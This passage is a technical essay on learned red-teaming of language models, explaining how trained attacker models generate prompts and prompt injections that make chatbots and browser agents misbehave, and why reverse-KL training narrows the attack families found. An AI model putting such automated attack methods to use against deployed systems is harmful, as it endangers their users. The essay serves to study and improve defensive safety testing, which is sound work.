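# How the choice of divergence in learned red-teaming shapes which failure modes get discovered

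## What is a learned attacker, and where does a divergence enter its training?

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, the attack is usually text, such as a question or a hidden instruction, that leads the model to insult its user, reveal private data or take an action nobody requested. People wrote these attacks by hand at first, and still write many of them that way. In learned red-teaming, developers train a second language model, the attacker, to write prompts that make the first model, the tested model, misbehave.

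A language model assigns a probability to every possible text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. An attacker is therefore a probability distribution over prompts, and training shifts that distribution towards prompts that make the target model fail. A divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The usual way of training an attacker amounts to minimising the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which has a reputation in statistics for producing fits that are too narrow. If attackers have the same fault, a company could run one for weeks, repair everything it finds and still miss many of the ways its model fails.

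### The training loop

The method comes from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022), which used one language model, the attacker, to write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. The team trained some attackers by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each output and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. The most aggressive of these attackers drew offensive replies with over 40% of its questions, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", in variations of a question about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

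In each turn of the loop, the attacker writes a prompt and the tested model answers it. A judge, which is a classifier or another language model, scores whether the answer counts as a failure. The training algorithm then adjusts the attacker to make prompts that led to high scores more probable.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, describes a small present-day version. The attacker has 14 billion parameters and works from a fixed list of 96 harmful behaviours. It writes 16 prompts for each, 1,536 in all, and the judge scores each prompt 1 or 0. The algorithm compares every prompt with the other fifteen for the same behaviour, raising the probability of those that beat the group's average and lowering the rest. If all sixteen succeed or all sixteen fail, the attacker learns nothing from that group. After two such updates, the tested model trains on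 up to 64 of the successful attacks, learning to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer. The loop then repeats against the hardened model. Tava points out that an attacker that keeps repeating similar attacks gives the tested model a narrower range of failures to learn from.

Developers now use such attackers on their own products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that the company trained by reinforcement learning against its browser agent. The attacker looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or web page that the agent reads during a task. Before committing to an attack, it can try a draft in a simulator and read a trace of how the agent would have behaved. OpenAI used what the attacker found to train a new version of the agent and improve the monitoring around it. The company followed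 with *GPT‑Red* (2026), a dedicated red-teaming model for finding vulnerabilities before wider deployment. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the attacker and defenders trained against each other. The attacker was rewarded for successful exploits, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their tasks.

### Attack families and failure modes

A failure mode is a kind of bad behaviour in the tested model, and an attack family is a group of prompts that succeed in the same way. For example, Perez and colleagues asked their chatbot 100,000 generated questions about phone numbers, and 3,206 of the replies contained a phone number. Sometimes the chatbot gave a hospital's or a private person's number as its own.

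The failure mode here is giving out a stranger's phone number. "What's your phone number?" and a politer version of the same question belong to one attack family, the direct request. Asking the chatbot to fill in a contact form, which might well cause the same failure, belongs to a second family. Suppose an attacker returns 5,000 successful prompts, all rewordings of the direct request. Its attack success rate, the share of its prompts that the judge counts as causing a failure, could be close to 100%. But a developer who used the list to teach the chatbot to decline direct requests would leave the contact form request unaddressed. The list would also miss other failure modes, such as the chatbot reciting its training data, which Perez and colleagues found with a different check on its replies.

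An attacker can thus be narrow in two respects, and some researchers handle them separately. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first generate a varied set of attack goals, which correspond roughly to failure modes, and then train a model to write attacks. Describing that work, OpenAI wrote that automated red teamers often repeat known strategies or come up with novel attacks that do not work.

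*PIPETTE*, a study of prompt injection reported by Zorz (2026) in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, provides some direct evidence that success rate is a poor guide to what a developer gets out of red-teaming. The researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and tested both versions against three attacks that were not used to train either one. The highest attack success rate was 47.5% against the version trained on PISmith's collection and 27.5% against the version trained on RL-Hammer's.

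Those percentages represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of only 40, all of which the unprotected model had already failed. The eight-task gap could be luck, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. *PIPETTE* (2026) suggests this happens because terms meant to reward diversity "can be satisfied through wording variations around a few attack strategies", and because coverage of unseen attacks stops growing during training. The two tools differ in more than their variety, so the comparison cannot establish the cause, but it does show that the tool with twice the success rate can produce the weaker defence.

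Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *DiveR-CT* to the goal of maximising a judge's toxicity score. Suppose the judge gives one reply a score of 0.96 and another 0.83. Both are failures worth repairing to a developer, and since the judge is imperfect, a person might well find the second reply worse. Training that maximises the score still pushes the attacker away from the prompt that produced the second reply and towards the one that produced the first.

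### The two directions of KL

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions by averaging the logarithm of their ratio. It is not symmetric, because the result depends on which distribution supplies the samples for the average. Let p be the target distribution, which training is supposed to reach, and q the distribution the attacker has learned.

Reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = the average of log(q/p) over samples from q

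Forward KL: KL(p‖q) = the average of log(p/q) over samples from p

Suppose that, for the chatbot with the phone numbers, the target distribution puts half its probability on direct requests and half on contact forms. The table shows both divergences, calculated with natural logarithms, for attackers that put less and less probability on contact forms.

| Attacker's share of direct requests / forms | Reverse KL(q‖p) | Forward KL(p‖q) |
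|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 99.99% / 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.69 | infinite |

Reverse KL levels off at log 2, about 0.69, as the attacker stops writing forms. It is averaged over the attacker's own samples, so if the attacker never writes a form, the average contains no term for the omission. The only penalty left is a mild one for writing direct requests twice as often as it should. Forward KL is averaged over samples from the target distribution, half of which are forms, and each form adds a larger penalty as the attacker's probability for it shrinks.

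If the attacker makes the opposite mistake, reverse KL is the larger of the two. When the target distribution puts 99% on direct requests and 1% on forms but the attacker splits its prompts evenly, reverse KL is 1.61 and forward KL is 0.64. *MaD-RL* (2026) gives the limiting cases, in which forward KL becomes infinite when the learned distribution gives zero probability to something the target distribution contains, and reverse KL becomes infinite when the learned distribution produces something the target distribution excludes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the customary labels, "mode covering" for forward KL and "mode seeking" for reverse KL. A mode here is a peak of the distribution, not a failure mode.

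Forward and reverse KL are both zero only when q and p are identical, so an attacker that could represent any distribution and was trained perfectly would learn the same distribution under either. Notation varies between papers, so readers need both the formula and the definitions of q and p to identify the direction. *TMPO* (2026), which is about training image generators, writes forward KL as KL(q‖p) because it uses q for the target distribution.

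### The standard objective and its optimum

The simplest objective is to maximise the average reward alone. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* why this fails for a model that is supposed to produce varied text. The optimal solution puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie exactly. Better exploration does not prevent this collapse, because the collapsed solution is what maximises the objective.

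Perez and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the model with which training began, the reference model. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, write the resulting objective for attackers in the form that most later work shares. With r(x) for the average score that prompt x earns from the judge and ref(x) for the probability that the reference model gives it, training maximises

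J(q) = average of r(x) over prompts from q − β·KL(q‖ref)

The penalty also keeps the prompts close to natural language, which matters because a simple filter can catch gibberish. The coefficient β sets how much reward is needed to offset a given departure from the reference model. Its size is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. Tava, for example, uses 0.005 with rewards of 0 and 1.

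The distribution that maximises J has a simple form:

p(x) = ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β) over all prompts, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Each prompt keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A small β makes p more peaked. To see that this is the optimum, write out both parts of J as sums over prompts:

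J(q) = Σ q(x)·r(x) − β·Σ q(x)·log[q(x)/ref(x)]

Move the reward inside the logarithm, using r(x) = β·log exp(r(x)/β):

J(q) = −β·Σ q(x)·log[q(x) / (ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β))]

By the definition of p, the denominator equals Z·p(x). Taking Z out of the logarithm gives

J(q) = β·log Z − β·KL(q‖p)

The term β·log Z does not depend on the attacker, so raising J is the same as lowering KL(q‖p), the reverse KL from the attacker to the target distribution, and J is highest when q equals p. Korbak and colleagues give this result for language models, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the identity in the same form. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) add that the gradients also agree, so the equivalence holds at each step of training and not only at the end.

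For example, suppose the reference model writes direct requests for a phone number 10% of the time, contact forms 1% of the time and small talk otherwise. Requests and forms always succeed and earn a reward of 1, small talk earns 0, and β is 0.2. If each group is treated as a single outcome, the target distribution is 86.2% direct requests, 8.6% forms and 5.2% small talk, and J reaches its maximum of 0.569. An attacker that writes only direct requests has a J of 0.539. Dropping contact forms entirely, along with small talk, therefore lowers J by only 0.03, and it raises the success rate from 94.8% to 100%. The forward KL from the target distribution to this attacker, however, is infinite.

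Developers end up with reverse KL because they can estimate KL(q‖p) using only prompts that the attacker generates, and the unknown Z drops out as a constant. Forward KL requires samples from p, which the attacker is being trained to produce.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the procedure as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and p as the posterior. Fitting a manageable distribution q to the posterior by minimising KL(q‖p) is the standard form of variational inference, which is known for underestimating the variance of what it approximates. This interpretation helps distinguish two errors that can look the same in the attacker's outputs. The developer may have specified a target distribution that is too narrow, or the attacker may have failed to match a broad one.

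### Three places for a divergence

A single training run can involve a divergence in three places, and writers use "forward KL" and "reverse KL" for all of them.

The visible divergence is the penalty towards the reference model, KL(q‖ref) in the standard objective. A developer can replace it with KL(ref‖q) by changing a line of code. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares these two penalties, under the names "reverse" and "forward" KL, and finds that the reverse penalty works better for mathematical reasoning. This result is about how to keep a model near its starting point. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that using forward KL as the penalty changes the shape of the optimal distribution but does not turn training into a forward-KL fit to any fixed target distribution.

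Choosing a reward, a reference model, β and the usual KL penalty implicitly sets another divergence, KL(q‖p), which measures distance to the target distribution. Korbak and colleagues state that this divergence differs from the penalty term. The comparison with variational inference concerns this implied divergence, as does the suspicion that attackers cover too little of the target distribution.

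A divergence also enters when a developer fits an attacker to attacks already collected. If d is the distribution of collected prompts, then KL(d‖q) = Σ d(x)·log d(x) − Σ d(x)·log q(x), and only the last sum depends on the attacker q. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the probability that the attacker gives to the collected prompts, which is ordinary supervised training. This is forward KL, so it heavily penalises leaving out a collected attack but does not penalise leaving out attacks that were never collected. Lee and colleagues use such a fit as the second stage of their method, on prompts gathered during a first stage that aims to sample attacks in proportion to their reward. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest linking d to p by treating a collection filtered for high reward as a rough stand-in for samples from p.

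The original experiment by Perez and colleagues used a divergence in three ways. They sampled half a million questions from an untrained attacker, kept the 18,444 that drew an offensive reply, and fitted a model to them, which is a forward-KL fit. They then trained that model further with reinforcement learning, using a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point. Together, the reward and the penalty implied a target distribution, which the attacker approached in the reverse-KL direction. The label "reverse-KL attacker" therefore describes only part of its training.

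Many disputes in this literature come from treating these as one choice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a proof that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, the concentration of a trained model's outputs on a few of the many good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues say in their title that the same objective is designed to produce mode collapse. Both start from the same formula for p. The proof shows that p gives every output some probability above zero, provided the reference model does. This is correct, but an output with a probability of one in a billion would probably not appear if the developer drew ten thousand prompts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study language models that improve on a single attempt at a problem while getting worse over many. They argue that researchers have overlooked other divergences as a remedy because they are attached to reverse KL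 as the penalty. Evidence for that remedy would not show that KL(q‖p) had caused the decline over many attempts, because a new penalty changes the target distribution too.

### The hypothesis

The worry about learned red-teaming combines two claims. The first is that minimising reverse KL makes the attacker settle on a few attack families, even when others would earn as much reward. The second is that such a narrow attacker gives its users false confidence, because they fix the failures it finds, see its success rate fall and conclude that the tested model is now safe.

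Either claim could be false while the other is true. Attackers might narrow because the target distribution is already peaked or because the algorithm stops exploring too early, and in those cases changing the divergence would not by itself restore the missing families. A narrow attacker might also do little harm if repairing one family also repaired its neighbours, or if developers judged coverage by something other than the attacker's success rate. Perez and colleagues wrote that a run that finds no failures is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases", which for a trained attacker is q.

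## Why does reverse KL underestimate spread?

Variational inference comes from Bayesian statistics, where an analyst combines prior beliefs with data to get a posterior distribution over several unknown quantities. The analyst can usually write the posterior up to a constant, but finding the constant means summing over every combination of the unknowns, which is often impossible. Variational inference turns the task into an optimisation problem, as Ganguly, Jain and Watchareeruetai explain in *Amortized Variational Inference* (2022). The analyst picks a family of simple distributions and searches it for the member q closest to the posterior p, usually as measured by reverse KL.

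The attacker's training has the same form, with the target distribution p as the posterior and Z as the unknown constant. Its objective satisfies J(q)/β = log Z − KL(q‖p). KL divergence is never negative, so J(q)/β is a lower bound on log Z. Statisticians call this bound the evidence lower bound.

The simple family that q comes from is often the mean-field family, which gives each unknown its own independent distribution. A mean-field q therefore cannot represent two unknowns that rise and fall together. If p has that structure, even the best mean-field q is wrong, and the choice of divergence determines how it is wrong.

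### Two correlated variables

Let p be a Gaussian over two variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.9. Let q consist of two independent Gaussians with mean 0 and the same variance v. The general formula that Margossian and Saul (2023) give in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* then reduces to

KL(q‖p) = v/0.19 − log v + ½·log 0.19 − 1

where 0.19 is 1 − 0.9². The slope in v is 1/0.19 − 1/v, which is zero at v = 0.19. In the other direction,

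KL(p‖q) = 1/v + log v − ½·log 0.19 − 1

and the slope is 1/v − 1/v², which is zero at v = 1. Forward KL recovers the true variance of each variable, and reverse KL gives less than a fifth of it. Each solution scores 0.83 on its own divergence and 3.43 on the other.

The term v/0.19 comes from averaging −log p over samples from q. It grows quickly with v because p is nearly empty in the two corners of the plane where the variables have opposite signs. For example, p is about 13,000 times as dense at (1, 1) as at (1, −1). Since q has independent variables, half of its samples have opposite signs whatever its variance, compared with 14% of samples from p. With a variance of 1, many of those samples would land far out in the empty corners. Shrinking q moves them towards the centre, where p is dense in every direction. The term −log v falls as q spreads out, and the sum of the two terms is smallest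 at v = 0.19, which is also the variance of one variable under p once the value of the other is known. Forward KL has no term like v/0.19, because its samples come from p and rarely land in the empty corners.

Anyone who relied on the reverse-KL fit would be overconfident, because the central interval that contains 95% of q's probability for one variable contains only 61% of p's.

Margossian and Saul prove that this happens for every Gaussian p with correlated variables. The best independent q never has a larger variance than p in any variable, has a smaller one in at least one, and always has lower entropy, a measure of overall spread. If every pair of variables has a correlation of 0.9, their formulas give q 19% of p's variance in each variable when there are two variables and 10% when there are 64, but the entropy gap per variable falls from 0.42 to 0.04. The entropy per variable can therefore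 be almost right even when q has only a tenth of p's variance in each variable.

### The price of dropping a mode

A Gaussian has only one peak, whereas the worry about attackers is that they abandon whole attack families. Suppose that q copies p perfectly inside some region and never samples outside it. If the outside holds a share m of p's probability, then inside the region q(x) = p(x)/(1 − m), because q has to spread the missing share over what remains. The ratio q/p is 1/(1 − m) at every point that q can produce, so its average logarithm is

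KL(q‖p) = −log(1 − m)

| Share of p that q drops | Reverse KL(q‖p) | Forward KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | infinite |
| 10% | 0.105 | infinite |
| 50% | 0.69 | infinite |
| 90% | 2.30 | infinite |
| 99% | 4.61 | infinite |

Reverse KL barely penalizes an attacker for dropping rare families, because the penalty for dropping a small share of the target distribution is roughly the share itself, however many families it contains. If one family holds 90% of the distribution and a hundred rare ones divide the rest, the penalty for dropping all hundred is only 0.105 nats.

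Multiplying the increase in reverse KL by β converts it into units of reward, which is why J fell only slightly when the phone-number attacker kept only direct requests. With Tava's β of 0.005, dropping half of the target distribution lowers the standard objective by only 0.0035. If rewards are 0 or 1, one extra failed prompt in about 290 would lower it by the same amount.

A restricted q drops a mode because doing so lets it fit the others more closely. Reverse KL penalizes the omission only lightly, but a q that could fit every mode would still do better by keeping them all. *CoDMD* (2026), which is about speeding up video generators, considers a q that stays within one component of a mixture. It splits the reverse KL into the divergence between q and that component, minus the logarithm of the component's weight. Neither term involves the other components.

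For example, let p have two equal peaks at −5 and 5, each with variance 1, and let q be a single Gaussian. One candidate for q is centered on the right-hand peak. The other has mean 0 and variance 26, the mean and variance of p as a whole.

| Candidate q | Reverse KL(q‖p) | Forward KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|
| On one peak (mean 5, variance 1) | 0.69 | 24.3 |
| Across both (mean 0, variance 26) | 3.71 | 0.94 |

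Reverse KL is lower for the candidate that misses half of the distribution. Forward KL is lower for the wide candidate, but 31% of that candidate's samples fall between −2 and 2, where p has about 0.1% of its probability. Similarly, a large share of an attacker's prompts would belong to no family of working attacks.

Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, prove that requiring q's variables to be independent can force it to cover only one component of p. Suppose p has one component in the bottom left of the plane and another in the top right, with nothing elsewhere. If q covers both, each of its two variables is sometimes low and sometimes high. Because the variables are independent, q also produces low-high and high-low pairs, which have zero probability under p, so the reverse KL is infinite. The best q therefore lies entirely within one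 component. If the variables are also independent within each component of p, the best q covers the heavier component and ignores the other, even when the weights are 51% and 49%.

Real distributions seldom have such clean gaps, and Sheng and colleagues also derive a bound for components that overlap slightly. For two equal Gaussian peaks on opposite sides of the origin, their bound implies that once each peak is just over 3.5 standard deviations from the origin along both axes, the best q places at most 1% of its probability on one of them. In their experiments, which peak q covered at a distance of 3 depended on where the optimisation started.

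### The ordering of divergences

Between the two KL divergences lies a family known as Rényi or α-divergences:

D(p‖q) = [the average of (p/q)^α over samples from q − 1] / [α(α − 1)]

As α approaches 0 this becomes reverse KL, and as it approaches 1 it becomes forward KL. Score-based divergences instead compare the slopes of log p and log q, averaged over samples from q in the reverse version and from p in the forward version. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) proves that when p is a correlated Gaussian and q is an independent Gaussian, ranking all of these divergences by the variance of the fitted q always gives the same order. The paper's formulas give these values for the pair of variables with a correlation of 0.9.

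| Divergence minimised | Variance of each variable (true value 1) | Entropy of q minus entropy of p |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse score-based | 0.105 | −1.42 |
| Reverse KL | 0.19 | −0.83 |
| Rényi, α = 0.1 | 0.21 | −0.74 |
| Rényi, α = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Rényi, α = 0.9 | 0.91 | +0.74 |
| Forward KL | 1 | +0.83 |
| Forward score-based | 1.81 | +1.42 |

No row has both the right variance and the right entropy, and Margossian and colleagues prove that none could. A Gaussian's entropy depends on the determinant of its covariance matrix, which is 0.19 for p. An independent q with the correct variances has a determinant of 1. If its determinant is 0.19 instead, its variances multiply to 0.19, so at least one of them is too small. This holds for any independent q, however it was chosen. Forward KL matches the variance of each variable but overstates the joint entropy, and the α that matches the entropy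 depends on the correlation and the number of variables.

The proof of the ordering covers only Gaussians. Margossian and colleagues also tested the ordering on six distributions, five of them non-Gaussian. The ordering by variance held on three of the six and failed on a small hierarchical model of test preparation in eight schools, a larger one of household radon, and a model of financial volatility. The ordering by entropy held on all six, although they tried the Rényi divergences only on the smaller problems, where the optimisation was stable. The direction of the bias therefore looks fairly dependable outside the Gaussian case for overall spread, but not for any single variable.

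### When q could represent everything

Every result so far depends on q coming from a family that does not contain p. If the family does contain p, every proper divergence, including both KL divergences, is minimized at q = p. Sheng and colleagues demonstrate this by rotating the axes by 45 degrees, which turns their pair of diagonal peaks into a distribution with independent variables. A mean-field fit in the rotated coordinates can then cover both peaks using the same reverse KL that had dropped one.

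This matters for attackers because a language model is far more flexible than a Gaussian. It generates a prompt one word fragment at a time, conditioning each on those before it, and can represent many separate families of prompts at once. The textbook explanation, that q drops modes because it cannot represent them all, therefore does not directly apply. Incomplete optimisation or a concentrated target distribution can still produce a narrow attacker.

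*A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro, 2024) studies incomplete optimisation in a deliberately easy case, where p has two Gaussian peaks in the plane with weights of one third and two thirds. The researchers first used a normalizing flow as q, which is a neural network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one. When each peak was 2.5 standard deviations from the centre, gradient descent on reverse KL produced a q that covered both peaks. At 3.1 standard deviations, q covered only one, although the network could represent two. They then gave q the same form as p, a mixture of two Gaussians with adjustable means and weights. It still collapsed, with one component settling on a peak and the other's weight shrinking to zero. When they fixed the weights at the correct values, both components could still move to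 the same peak.

In their equations for the means, the force that pushes q's two components apart fades exponentially as they separate, so well-separated components move almost independently. Each moves towards whichever peak attracts it from its starting position, and if both start on the same side, neither is pushed across to the other peak. Above a critical distance between the peaks, the collapsed solution, with both components on one peak, is stable, and whether training ends there depends on the starting point. In high dimensions, random starting points have a fair chance of separating the components only if the number of dimensions is below roughly the fourth power of the distance from a peak to the centre.

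The phone-number attacker shows how weak the corrective force can become. Suppose that the target distribution is half direct requests and half contact forms, and that the attacker currently writes forms 0.01% of the time. Language models turn scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax, and the slopes with respect to the score for forms are

Reverse KL: q(form) × [log(q(form)/p(form)) − KL(q‖p)] = −0.0009

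Forward KL: q(form) − p(form) = −0.5

Both slopes are negative, so both divergences push the attacker to write more forms, but forward KL pushes about 540 times as hard. The reverse-KL slope is multiplied by q(form), so its push fades as forms disappear. These slopes are exact, but in practice the attacker has to estimate them from its own prompts, and 86% of batches of 1,536 prompts, the size Tava uses, would contain no forms. Two divergences with the same optimum can therefore produce very different attackers after any realistic amount of training.

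Later work also finds that models can lose modes they are expressive enough to represent. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) finds that collapse is an attractor of the training dynamics for a linear flow trained on reverse KL. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) reports that autoregressive models, the class that includes language models, can lose modes too. It describes annealing as a natural remedy, where training starts on a flattened version of the target distribution and gradually sharpens it. For an attacker, this would mean starting with a large β and lowering it.

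### Estimating forward KL without samples from p

The standard way to estimate forward KL is importance sampling, which draws samples from q and weights each by p/q, so that samples q produces too rarely count for more. Since Z is unknown, the analyst divides the weights by their sum, which cancels Z. The estimate becomes exact with infinitely many samples but is biased with any finite number.

For the attacker that writes forms 0.01% of the time, a form has a weight of 5,000 and a direct request a weight of 0.5. About 90% of batches of 1,000 prompts contain no forms, so all their weights are equal and the estimate leaves forms out entirely. If a single form appears, it takes 91% of the total weight and dominates the update. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves more generally that the distribution represented by a finite set of normalised weights,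 averaged over batches, is never further from q in forward KL than p is. Training this way therefore moves the attacker towards an approximation of the target distribution that tends to resemble what it already writes.

Forward KL can then underestimate spread as well. Naesseth, Lindsten and Blei (2020) show this in *Markovian Score Climbing* by fitting a Gaussian to a skewed distribution of one variable. The Gaussian that minimises forward KL has the same mean and variance as the target, so they could check the result exactly. With two samples per step, training on normalised weights converged to a variance that was too small.

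Their remedy, which gives the paper its name, carries one sample over from each step to the next. At every step the algorithm

1. puts the retained sample in a pool with fresh samples from q;
2. weights everything in the pool by p/q;
3. picks one member at random in proportion to its weight and retains it;
4. adjusts q to make that member more probable.

A sample from a region that q neglects has a very large weight, so it tends to stay in the pool until q learns to produce others like it. Naesseth and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the method converges to a local optimum of the true forward KL, and on the lopsided example it found the right variance. The correction made little difference in classifying three standard datasets, where the two methods' error rates were within 0.003 of each other. The method also needs good fresh samples. When these came from the prior instead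 of q, the error on one dataset rose from 0.227 to 0.456.

Importance sampling from a reverse-KL fit becomes much harder in high dimensions. According to *Variational Refinement for Importance Sampling Using the Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Jerfel, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the number of samples needed grows exponentially with KL(p‖q). For the reverse-KL fit to the two correlated variables, that divergence was 3.43, and exp(3.43) is about 31. For ten independent copies of the pair, the divergence is 34.3, and exp(34.3) is about 8 × 10¹⁴.

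Geffner and Domke (2021) measured this effect in *Empirical Evaluation of Biased Methods for Alpha Divergence Minimization*. Their p was a Gaussian with independent variables whose variances ranged from about 0.2 to 10, and their q used a single variance for all of them. With many variables, the best value for that variance is about 5.1 under forward KL and 2.5 under reverse KL. They ran the weighted estimators with 10, 100 and 1,000 samples per step. With 10 variables, 100 samples were enough to recover the forward-KL value almost exactly. With 100 or 1,000 variables, the results shifted towards the reverse-KL value. With 100 or more variables, two samples held almost all of the weight, however many they drew.

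The same thing happened on real data. In a logistic regression with 61 unknowns, 100 samples gave a nearly optimal fit, but with 120 unknowns even 1,000 samples left the variances close to the reverse-KL solution. The estimators for other α-divergences behaved similarly. Geffner and Domke could not explain theoretically why the results drifted towards reverse KL in particular, and they considered this a fairly benign way to fail. It is less benign for someone who chose forward KL to avoid a narrow fit, because code meant to minimise forward KL returns roughly the reverse-KL solution.

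Some gradient estimators have no systematic error but far more random noise than signal. *On the Difficulty of Unbiased Alpha Divergence Minimization* (Geffner and Domke, 2020) measures this with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the average gradient divided by the gradient's average squared length. For a standard Gaussian p with 128 variables and a q with twice the correct standard deviation, the ratio is 1/3 for reverse KL and about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for α = 0.4. To match the reverse KL ratio, each gradient at α = 0.4 would have to be averaged over roughly 4 billion samples. This is a favourable case, since q could represent p exactly.

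Their training runs support this. Reverse KL converged in about 30 steps with 8, 32 or 128 variables. With 32 variables and α = 1.5, training did not converge within 1,000 steps, even with 10,000 samples per step. With 128 variables, it barely progressed at any non-zero α they tried. Trouble appeared earlier on real data, where a logistic regression with 14 unknowns needed at least 1,000 samples per step at α = 0.3, and training barely progressed on problems with about 40 unknowns.

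None of these experiments involved text, and prompts have no direct equivalent of the number of variables in a Gaussian. But the obstacle is the ratio p/q, which for a prompt is a product of one factor per word fragment, so small mismatches multiply over the prompt's length in the same way. Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference*, conclude that mass-covering divergences are effective in low dimensions, but that in moderate to high dimensions it is better to keep reverse KL and make q more flexible. Forward KL does sometimes work well. In the parameter-estimation problem in *Mitigating mode collapse in normalizing flows by annealing with an adaptive schedule* (2025), reverse KL was prone to collapse, and mixing it with the importance-sampled forward loss gave no improvement over the forward loss alone.

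Other researchers try to make the weights less extreme. *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) moves from q to p through a series of intermediate distributions, so each step needs only mild reweighting, and perturbs the duplicated samples along the way. *Globally Convergent Variational Inference* (2025) avoids weights by drawing the unknowns from the prior and simulating data from them, which yields exact samples for a forward-KL objective averaged over simulated datasets.

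A rough counterpart to that last approach in red-teaming is to sample prompts from the reference model and keep the ones that succeed. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a very small β, the kept prompts are samples from the target distribution. Perez and colleagues built their first collection of successful questions this way. The method finds only what the reference model already writes often enough. In their half a million attempts, an attack family that accounts for one prompt in a million would, more likely than not, never have appeared.

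## Is a narrow attacker the fault of the divergence or of its target distribution?

A language model can represent many families of prompts at once, so the limits of a Gaussian do not explain why an attacker writes only one. GX-Chen and colleagues examine the target distribution instead, and find that under common settings, even a model that perfectly optimised the standard objective would produce output with little variety. A narrow attacker may therefore be the correct solution to its training problem.

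### Three attack families

Suppose three attack families work against a tested model. The reference model generates prompts from family A with probability 0.02, from B with probability 0.002 and from C with probability 0.0002. All other prompts fail and earn a reward of 0. If every prompt in a family earns the same reward, the formula for the optimum applies to whole families, and each family's share is proportional to ref·exp(r/β).

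If all three families earn a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, then exp(1/β) is about 22,026, which gives A a weight of 440.5, B 44.1 and C 4.4, while the failing prompts keep a weight of 0.98. Dividing by the total gives 89.9% for A, 9.0% for B, 0.9% for C and 0.2% for failures. The attacker almost always succeeds, but the families keep the 100:10:1 ratio they had before training.

GX-Chen and colleagues derive the general rule from the ratio of two prompts' probabilities, in which Z cancels:

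log[p(x)/p(y)] = log[ref(x)/ref(y)] + [r(x) − r(y)]/β

When the rewards are equal, the last term is zero, so β doesn't affect the families' relative probability. Changing β then only moves probability between successful and failing prompts. When the rewards differ, the formula divides the difference by β and exponentiates the result, so a small difference can greatly change the families' relative probability.

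| Rewards of A, B, C | β | A | B | C | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, untrained | – | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.1 | 89.9% | 9.0% | 0.90% | 330 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.90% | 330 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.1 | 96.1% | 3.5% | 0.13% | 2,300 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.01 | almost 100% | 0.00045% | 0.000000002% | 145 billion |

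Every row describes a perfectly trained attacker, apart from the reference model in the first.

Rewards can differ even when the judge returns only 0 or 1, because r(x) is an average over the tested model's replies, which often vary from one attempt to the next. A prompt that works nine times in ten has a reward of 0.9. With Tava's β of 0.005, that shortfall of 0.1 divides the prompt's probability by about 485 million relative to one that always works. Graded scores cause the same problem. A judge scored Zhao and colleagues' two replies at 0.96 and 0.83. At a β of 0.01, prompts with those rewards would differ in probability by a factor of about 440,000 if the reference model wrote both equally often.

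GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a small model that chooses among 100 outcomes. One good outcome had a reward of 0.75, and another had a reward of 1 but a lower reference probability. The formula predicts that the optimal distribution switches from favoring the first to favoring the second as β falls below about 0.132. The trained model gave more probability to the first at a β of 0.15 and to the second at 0.10.

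### Does a KL penalty prevent collapse?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* trains a generator that is close to an attacker. It inserts errors into mathematical solutions and is rewarded when a second model fails to detect them. The paper's proof that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse relies on the optimum giving every output a nonzero probability.

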